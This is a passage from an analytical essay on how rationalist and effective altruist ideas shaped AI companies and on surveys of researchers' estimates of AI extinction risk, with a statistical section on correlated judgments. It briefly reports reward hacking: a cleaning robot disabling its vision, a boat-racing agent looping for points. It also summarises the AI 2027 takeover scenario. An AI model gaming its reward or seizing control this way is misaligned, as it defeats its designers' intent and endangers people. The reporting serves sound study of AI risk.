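On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question them about MIRI's plans. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opened by saying that the three of them often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy. Yudkowsky held that designers had to build safety into an AI from the ground up. Amodei asked him to suppose that in ten or twenty years Google had trained a broad visual system by statistical learning. Nobody would understand exactly how it worked inside, but Amodei doubted that an AI containing it would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky said he was fairly comfortable with that kind of learning at the level of power it had then, but would worry much more about the same algorithms on a computer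 the size of the moon.

So Amodei had heard the argument at length from its best-known advocate and disputed a good part of it. Yet he now puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Yudkowsky's case may have gradually persuaded him, or he may have changed his mind while leading the work on OpenAI's large language models in the years between. The transcript doesn't show which, but it suggests that he probably didn't simply copy Yudkowsky.

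In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's staff expected the partnership to do more good than the money, so they were openly paying for influence. They also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, by then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some effective altruists still object to the conflict of interest. The arrangement also makes it harder to trace which way ideas moved, because OpenAI's researchers were advising Open Philanthropy while it was trying to influence OpenAI.

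Nobody has shown what the board seat changed. One participant in an EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, recalled that Altman had not been selling the seat under pressure, but had offered it more as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy could take or leave. Another said it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes. An outsider would need to know what the rest of the board would have done without Karnofsky, and there is no record of that.

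Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined it. Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who also served on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, was already a member. On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, dismissed Altman. Metz and colleagues report that the four no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors pressed them to reinstate him, employees threatened to leave with him, and after five days the board reversed its decision.

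Toner and McCauley held only two of the six board seats and could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever, who had come to AI through Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, and D'Angelo. Many observers nevertheless saw the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists. The law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not worry about product safety or the pace of development. The episode shows that people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities held formal power at the company, but it gives little reason to think that the rest of the staff shared their opinions. Employees' readiness to leave with Altman suggests that many did not, although they also had shares to protect.

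Amodei and other researchers had earlier asked the board to push Altman out because they were unhappy with OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. They failed, and left to start Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's first funding came largely from people who shared its founders' fears. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a round of $124 million in which Dustin Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested, according to Longterm Wiki. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and then the best-known effective altruist donor, led the next round in 2022, months before his exchange, FTX, collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud.

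Tallinn is one of the clearest cases of these ideas changing someone's mind and then influencing his investments. He has said repeatedly that Yudkowsky's essays convinced him of the danger in 2009, and he later held about 1% of DeepMind through his investment fund. But Anthropic's backers chose a company whose founders were already worried, so their investments cannot explain the founders' beliefs. Anthropic might even have been founded without this money, since prominent AI researchers could usually raise ordinary venture capital. By 2023 Amazon had agreed to invest $4 billion and Google $2 billion, far more than the early backers had invested.

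### Jobs and training

Hiring brought the most people with these ideas into the companies. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao (2025) links the influx to effective altruist funding for AI safety research, which passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022 after averaging less than half as much over the previous seven years. Writers on the communities' forums encouraged readers to take jobs at the major laboratories, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, which they thought had too few watchdogs. The new hires expanded Anthropic and refilled the OpenAI safety teams that Anthropic's founders had left.

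80,000 Hours gave people the same encouragement in a more organised way. It ranks AI among the most pressing problems and helps people find work on it through a podcast, a job board and individual advice. The EA Forum essay *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that 80,000 Hours highlights researchers and neglects people who build organisations, and attributes this to the academic origins of both communities. If this is right, the advice would have steered people towards research more than management.

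Training programmes were the next step after the advice. The best known, MATS, grew out of a student initiative on existential risk at Stanford. It pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks, and some of the mentors work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A scholar can therefore meet a future employer, learn its methods and informally hear colleagues' estimates of catastrophe in one summer. Other people moved directly from the older institutions, as Evan Hubinger did from MIRI to Anthropic.

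Recruits also brought a vocabulary, and its spread is easier to trace than the spread of opinions. Hao lists p(doom), "timelines" for a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive, and "takeoff" for the passage from AGI to superintelligence. OpenAI's 2021 research road map used "hardware overhang", a term for spare computing power that could let AI advance suddenly once somebody found the right software. The shared terms are solid evidence of contact but poor evidence of agreement, since a researcher who dismisses the risk of catastrophe can still have a timeline for AGI.

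Hao goes further and writes that effective altruism quickly "indoctrinated" people who were attracted to its premise. She describes a Bay Area set who worked, lived and dated almost entirely with one another, which likely discouraged dissent. For most recruits, though, the worry about AI must have come before the job, because it was their reason for applying. Some got it from a friend in a student group and others from a book, and hiring records don't show which.

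### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to describe this process in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied how social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain the AI safety community. The term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociology of science and means the shared practices by which a group of experts produces claims and decides which to believe. Their study was qualitative and examined what the community's members do and write in four places.

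- **Web forums and career advice.** Newcomers find an audience and a reading list on the forums, and advisers direct them towards jobs.
- **Forecasting.** Members publish and compare predictions about when advanced AI will arrive and how badly it might go.
- **Research papers.** Safety researchers share papers through the community's own sites as well as through academic channels.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for work on problems that they have defined. The contest that Bates entered is a mixed example, because its organisers told entrants what range to expect but also offered to pay people who argued them out of it.

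The researchers argue that the four reinforce one another. Someone who enters a competition reads the forums to prepare, cites a forecast found there, and may take a job an adviser suggested. As members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, they continue to influence how everyone else discusses AI. Princeton CITP, where Ahmed was working, also announced a companion project on the working practices of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

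The study opens with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models at a technology company. Ahmed and colleagues say that this approximates a real path, and the history of hiring supports this. But their student is already curious about the ethics of AI before looking for like-minded people, so even in this example some of the interest comes before the community.

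The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. The study is therefore likely to be critical, though that doesn't make its description wrong. A more serious limit is that Ahmed and colleagues did not record anyone's estimate of catastrophe before and after joining the community. They also chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, such as AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms, so the study can't show whether this community is more closed than other young fields.

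### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's career shows how hard it can be to tell whether ideas are moving from these communities to the AI companies or the other way. He worked for research groups close to effective altruism, and in 2021 he posted a year-by-year forecast on LessWrong of how AI would develop up to 2026. He then joined OpenAI, and resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. In April 2025 he and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and rapidly reach superintelligence. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill almost everyone.

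The scenario reached readers well beyond the forums. Douthat (2025), in *The Forecast for 2027?*, interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* the following month. People in the laboratories read the scenario too, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who praised it in his newsletter. But nobody seems to have published data on how many employees read it or whether it changed their estimates.

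Before joining OpenAI, Kokotajlo already held views broadly similar to those in the scenario he later wrote with Alexander. He also learned things at OpenAI that outsiders couldn't, so readers could easily mistake the forecast for independent confirmation, from inside the industry, of what rationalists had been predicting. An Anthropic engineer who raised their estimate after reading it would have been responding partly to news from a rival laboratory and partly to an argument that had been on LessWrong for years.

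### Anthropic and the effective altruist label

Anthropic has the closest connections to the rationalist and effective altruist communities of any large AI company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. An EA Forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, reports that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and that Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th. In 2025 the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company.

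Anthropic's leaders don't describe it that way. Daniela Amodei, its president, told an interviewer in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology of effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, by then her husband, had joined the staff that January to help with safety strategy. Askell, who was once married to William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation. Effective altruists found these answers evasive, and the post collected the company's ties to the movement as a rebuttal.

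Hao attributes this reticence to the collapse of FTX in November 2022, after which effective altruism went out of fashion and many people in the technology industry dropped the label but kept the friendships, values and jargon. Asking employees whether they are effective altruists is therefore an imperfect way to measure the movement's influence, because it will miss some people who think like one. Counting everyone who once signed a pledge to give a tenth of their income to charity, or who married into the movement, would also mislead, because neither commits a person to any view about superintelligence.

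Anthropic has outgrown its origins. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, with about 5,300 employees according to d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026). Even if its first hundred recruits had all been effective altruists, they would make up less than 2% of a staff that size. Some of its early habits have lasted. D'Ancona, who is scathing about the company, reports pledges by the founders to give away 80% of their equity and by employees to give away 50%. The prospectus for the trillion-dollar share offering used Bostrom's term, warning investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei told the crowd that the company had been obsessed with safety from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

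Some former allies no longer believe it. On the day of the listing, more than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credited the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture. But he judged that the company's own draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly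 better than no bill.

The two sides of this dispute mostly agree that AI could end humanity, but they disagree about whether a company worried about that danger should build it. Treating the movement and the company as a single body of opinion would therefore misrepresent both.

### Ideas that came by other ways

Some of the most influential converts owed little to either community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio dismissed Legg's forecasts for years, and Legg told TIME that both had thought him "pretty crazy". In 2023 they abruptly changed their minds and said they expected human-level AI within five to twenty years. Hinton has said that the abilities of the new language models persuaded him, including explaining why a joke is funny. Engineers at Google and OpenAI had built these models, and he could test them himself.

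Even so, the rationalist and effective altruist communities may have shaped what Hinton and Bengio concluded once they believed AGI was near. By 2023, the communities had already published a full account of why it might be dangerous. Someone who had sincerely and with good reason changed his mind about timing could then adopt the rest of the argument without checking it much further. Neither man's public statements show how much he worked out for himself.

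Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that academics formalised many of modern AI's basic methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and that safety researchers later built their own intellectual world outside academia. But the separation was never complete. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described the fear of misdirected machines in terms that any machine learning researcher would recognise. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision.

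Researchers had already seen AI systems pursue the wrong goal in their ordinary work. In 2016 an OpenAI team trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, the program scored more by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. Researchers who had never read LessWrong could suspect from this that a machine could persistently pursue the wrong goal. The argument that such a machine could end humanity required further steps, which the rationalist and effective altruist communities had already written out.

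## How high are practitioners' estimates, and who gives the highest?

The typical published AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at around 5%. People whose job is to reduce that risk typically say 20% or 30%. Evan Hubinger gives a figure of more than 10%, but only for the next ten years. These people were answering different questions, and only the 5% figure comes from a sample of thousands.

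### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who hosted the dinner parties where guests compared their p(doom)s, led all four surveys. Each time, her team wrote to people who had recently published at the field's leading conferences, whether or not they had shown any interest in AI risk.

The team invited 1,634 researchers in 2016, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors at two large machine learning conferences, and 738 people took part, a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a much larger survey in 2023. The team collected about 21,800 names from six conferences and journals, reached 18,459 working email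 addresses, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Of those reached, 2,778 people (15%) responded. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

The team asked all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

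Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and the period they specified.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
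| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means were much higher than the medians. The mean was 14.4% for the 100-year question, a figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes, and 16.2% for the same question without a time limit. A minority of very worried respondents accounts for the difference, since one who answers 90% adds as much to the total as eighteen who answer 5%. A journalist could accurately report either a 5% or a 14% risk, but the median of 5% better describes the typical researcher.

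Researchers still use the 2023 answers as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of the 1,321 researchers with those of 241 language models from 33 developers, which were asked the question with no time limit. The team cautions that the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls. Treating the models' answers as 241 further opinions would therefore partly count the original survey again.

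### How the wording changes the answers

The median estimate was 10% on the question about losing control of AI and 5% on the one that named no particular mechanism. Yet losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference in opinion was also smaller than it looks from the medians, since 51% answered 10% or more on the first question and 47% did on the second. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. A four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance, although the 2022 respondents showed the same pattern.

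Wording had a far larger effect on dates. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

In the most extreme example of how the way a question is asked can change estimates, the organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked college graduates about extinction from AI. They gave some of them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers' answers depend as much on how the question is asked, their 5% median means very little.

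AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also typed numbers well above 10, which are hard to explain as rounded versions of a tiny probability. This answers the worry about rounding, but not the worry that people with no settled opinion will give whatever number the form's design seems to suggest. For instance, someone who has to divide 100% among five listed outcomes may leave a little for each out of politeness. Yet the three questions that asked about a single outcome gave medians at least as high. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave somewhat higher answers. If reflection usually reminded people how rare extinction is, their answers would have been lower.

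Another weakness, which Grace concedes, is that her team's questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of the 5% applies to each. Some respondents commented that they had other terrible outcomes in mind. The headline "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" would therefore overstate their answers.

### Who answered and who paid

Critics of the surveys suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, which could in principle make the results badly misleading. About 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't reply. If all of them would have said 1%, the median for the whole group would be 1%, whatever the respondents said.

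Grace's team tried to keep opinions about risk from affecting who took the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% finished. The 2022 survey was weaker on this point, because only 73% finished it.

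The team also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, which probably lowered the overall estimate a little, since researchers who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, since those who expect AI to end badly have a reason not to go into it. This would also lower the estimate.

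The best evidence against the critics comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they can hardly have answered out of long-standing alarm. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. They may have learned something that raised their estimates, or they may have thought about the subject because it already frightened them. The paper's tables contradict each other about people who had thought more. One shows 71% of them putting over 10% on an extremely bad outcome, while another gives them a median of 5%.

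This makes it very unlikely that the 5% came from people strongly worried about AI. But people who dislike speculating about the far future may have ignored the email, and they might have given lower numbers or refused to give any.

The surveys also have close ties to the communities. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, paid for them, and the paper's acknowledgements include Tallinn, William MacAskill and Daniel Kokotajlo, along with the sceptical Nuño Sempere. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that about $100,000 of it went to paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including MIRI's and Oxford's, and got similar response rates, though she admits this wasn't a careful experiment.

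The choice of questions is probably a bigger problem than pressure from funders, because people from the communities made that choice and so decided that thousands of researchers should give a probability of extinction at all. The best check is a 2019 survey designed by another team, which sent a similar set of five outcomes to 2,652 machine learning researchers. Of these, 524 took part, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. That is lower than 5%, and nearer to the 3% that AI experts gave in the forecasting tournament, but it isn't negligible. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

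### People who work on the risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to pass the questions on. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

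Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first as a result of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and the second as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

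These figures are four to six times the 5% from the AI Impacts surveys, but the two aren't directly comparable because Bensinger's questions covered a broader outcome. A future in which humanity survives comfortably but achieves a tenth of what it might have would count as drastically worse, though few people would call it extinction or disempowerment. One respondent said they would have given a lower answer if the question had meant only a destroyed world, and a higher one if it had meant any future far short of the best, so they gave a number in between. Bensinger's questions were narrower in one respect, since they left out criminals and governments who use obedient AI to do terrible things.

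The two groups of respondents differ even more. Grace's team wrote to people because they had published a paper on AI, while Bensinger wrote to people because they worked on its dangers. Few people take such a job if they think the danger is negligible. A survey at a Harvard event shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Before the event, the survey's organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they were far more pessimistic than most professionals.

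Bensinger acknowledged that some respondents had been following an online argument about these probabilities and may have anchored on it. Respondents also knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. The median answer to the second question was 70% among those five and 26% among the other 22.

A second team surveyed some of the same organisations at around the same time, and got a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. This question included misuse, which should if anything have made the estimates higher than Bensinger's, but only one of the 43 people who named an employer was from MIRI. The form also differed, with respondents choosing from a list that began at 0.0001% and offered fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

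In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety polled their guests, which allows a fairer comparison with Grace's respondents. The 59 people who let the organisers share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. On the similar 100-year question, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Some of the gap may come from the two years of rapid progress between the polls. Some of the rest probably comes from when people expect AGI. The summit's guests expected it by about 2033, and people who don't expect it for decades have more reason to hope that someone will solve the problem in time.

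People near the rationalist and effective altruist communities appear to give estimates several times higher than the field's, even when the questions are worded similarly. They also disagree with one another. In Bensinger's survey, the gap between MIRI and everyone else who named an employer was 44 percentage points, larger than any gap between the typical safety researcher and the typical published machine learning researcher. In 2017 Bensinger had guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at the main organisations would answer above 10% to a question very like the survey's first, but only 11 out of 19 did.

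### The companies in 2026

The statements that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from people inside the AI companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked on training models, of racing towards superintelligence. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but felt they had to reach superintelligence first, because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

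Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with much of this while keeping their jobs. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate in a reply to Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports that he rated the risk from current models as low, so his estimate depends on what the companies build next.

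Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, though Nolan noted that his figure was close to the 10% that researchers gave in 2022 for losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and counts only the death of everyone, while the researchers' estimate covers all of future time and also counts permanent disempowerment.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was describing his impression, not reporting a count. If he is right, the companies differ from the wider field. In the 2023 survey, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those with twenty or more years in their area. Senior people at an AI company may know things that others don't. They may also have joined early, and Anthropic's early staff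 came largely from the AI safety community.

Others have been less precise. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That wording doesn't show whether he still puts the chance of AI takeover at 22%.

Larger groups of employees have also expressed concern without giving estimates. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow the automation of AI development. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to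 stop.

All of these people chose to speak or sign, which limits what anyone can infer about their colleagues. If only one in fifty employees at a company of 5,000 gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance, that would still be 100 people, enough for months of news coverage. Even if every signatory of the July letter had worked at Anthropic, three-quarters of its roughly 5,300 staff would not have signed. On the other hand, some who agreed with the letter presumably kept quiet to protect their careers, or because a share sale was approaching. A person could also sign it out of concern about cyberattacks or unemployment, with a p(doom) of 1%. Some critics suggest that alarm is good publicity because it makes a company's product sound powerful enough to end the world. Coxon anticipated this objection, writing "This is not a marketing stunt".

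Interviews avoid some of these problems, because the interviewers choose whom to approach. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spoke to 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. However, the interviewees worried most often about concentrated power and secret progress, not extinction, and 25 people are too few to represent the staff of several large companies. A survey that sampled employees at random, promised them anonymity and used Grace's wording would be far more informative than resignation letters.

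Some evidence also suggests that the wider field has become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When Grace's team asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one. The two surveys asked different questions, and people can want AI to slow down for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the 5% has risen.

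### The low estimates

Many practitioners put the risk far lower. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put it below 0.01%, less than the chance that an asteroid wipes us out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on AI safety for more than a decade, puts it at 99.9%. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%, at least a thousand times LeCun's estimate, although both are leading experts in the field.

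Many AI researchers also think catastrophe is unlikely, though few give estimates as low as LeCun's. In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents gave less than a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Over half said that other people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Since the median estimate was 5%, some of these researchers must have given at least 5%. Presumably they thought the public worried about the wrong risks or exaggerated the real ones.

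### How much the communities could explain

Rationalists and effective altruists can account for little of the 5% median. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and anyone active in AI safety would surely have said so. Even if all of those people belonged to the two communities, removing them would barely change the median. The regional results also suggest that the communities had limited influence, since the respondents with the highest regional median had studied in Asia, far from the Bay Area and Oxford, where the communities are centered.

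The field's estimates did not rise as the rationalist and effective altruist communities became famous. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, when few machine learning researchers would have heard of MIRI, and it was 5% again in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and respondents' expected date for human-level machines moved thirteen years earlier. Yet the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Part of that fall may come from people who abandoned the 2022 questionnaire halfway through, but there is little sign in it of alarm spreading from these communities to the wider field.

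This doesn't make the 5% estimate well founded. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, so many of them were probably guessing, perhaps based on a film or a newspaper article. The rationalist and effective altruist communities may also have influenced the answers indirectly by writing the question. But two small social movements are not enough to explain why AI researchers take extinction seriously at all.

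The two movements could explain the highest estimates much more easily than the rest. Among groups of professionals, MIRI's staff gave the highest figure, 70%, followed by safety researchers and guests at the 2026 summit, at about 25% each. Hubinger came to Anthropic from MIRI, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Hinton is the most prominent exception, because his estimate is well above the field's median but he has spent almost his entire career outside both movements.

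## When do many similar estimates count as one?

The 59 guests at the 2026 summit gave a median estimate of 25%. How much we can learn about AI from that figure depends on how many separate judgments went into it. There would be 59 if every guest had studied the question alone, and only one if 58 of them had adopted the estimate of an admired colleague. The real number is somewhere in between, and statisticians, economists and philosophers have all studied cases like this.

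### Judges who make the same mistakes

Averaging many estimates helps because people's errors partly cancel. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and some too low, and the average is usually closer than a typical guess. But if they have all read the same misleading sign on the pen, they err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of *n* judges makes an error with variance *v*, the average squared size of the error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*, divided by *n*²:

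variance of the average = [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = (*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For *m* independent judges, *r* is 0 and the variance is simply *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the correlated group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Number of judges | Worth, if *r* = 0.1 | Worth, if *r* = 0.3 |
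|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Any number, at most | 10 | 3.3 |

The ceiling in the last row is 1/*r*. One can think of *r* as the share of each judge's error that comes from something they have in common, such as a book they all read. Averaging over more judges gradually removes the rest of the error but leaves this shared part.

Much of the theory comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. It also found that the value of consulting one more source can fall very rapidly. This surprised people enough that a later note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), tried to explain the intuition.

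Nobody can measure *r* for p(doom), because that would require knowing the right answer, but even a small *r* would matter. If the 1,321 researchers who answered Grace's question with no time limit had errors correlated at only 0.1, they would count as about ten independent judges. That is still far more than most people have to go on, but we can infer very little about the accuracy of the average from the size of the sample.

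The formula also assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, but real judges come in clusters. If the errors of 100 people correlate at 0.3, recruiting another 900 like them adds less than a tenth of an independent judge. Ten people from an unrelated group add 2.7, even if their own errors also correlate at 0.3. So a few informed people who learned about AI in some other way can add more than several hundred extra members of the same circle.

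### One argument heard three times

One person can make the same mistake alone, and it is easiest to see in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1:99. Ana and Ben each updated in a way that amounts to multiplying the odds once, by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

If a listener starts at odds of 1:99 for an AI catastrophe and hears an argument that should multiply those odds by 5, the new odds are 5:99, or about 5%. If the listener hears the same argument from three people and treats it as three independent pieces of evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 125:99, or about 56%. The arithmetic is correct and the listener may be honest, so the only error is counting one argument as three.

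People who compare their p(doom)s can count the same evidence more than once without noticing. Suppose two friends both start at 1%, read the same essay and move to 5%. Each then learns that the other's odds have risen by a factor of 5, treats this as new evidence and moves to odds of 25:99, or 20%. If they meet again and each treats the other's latest rise as new evidence, they reach 56%, although neither has learned anything about AI since reading the essay.

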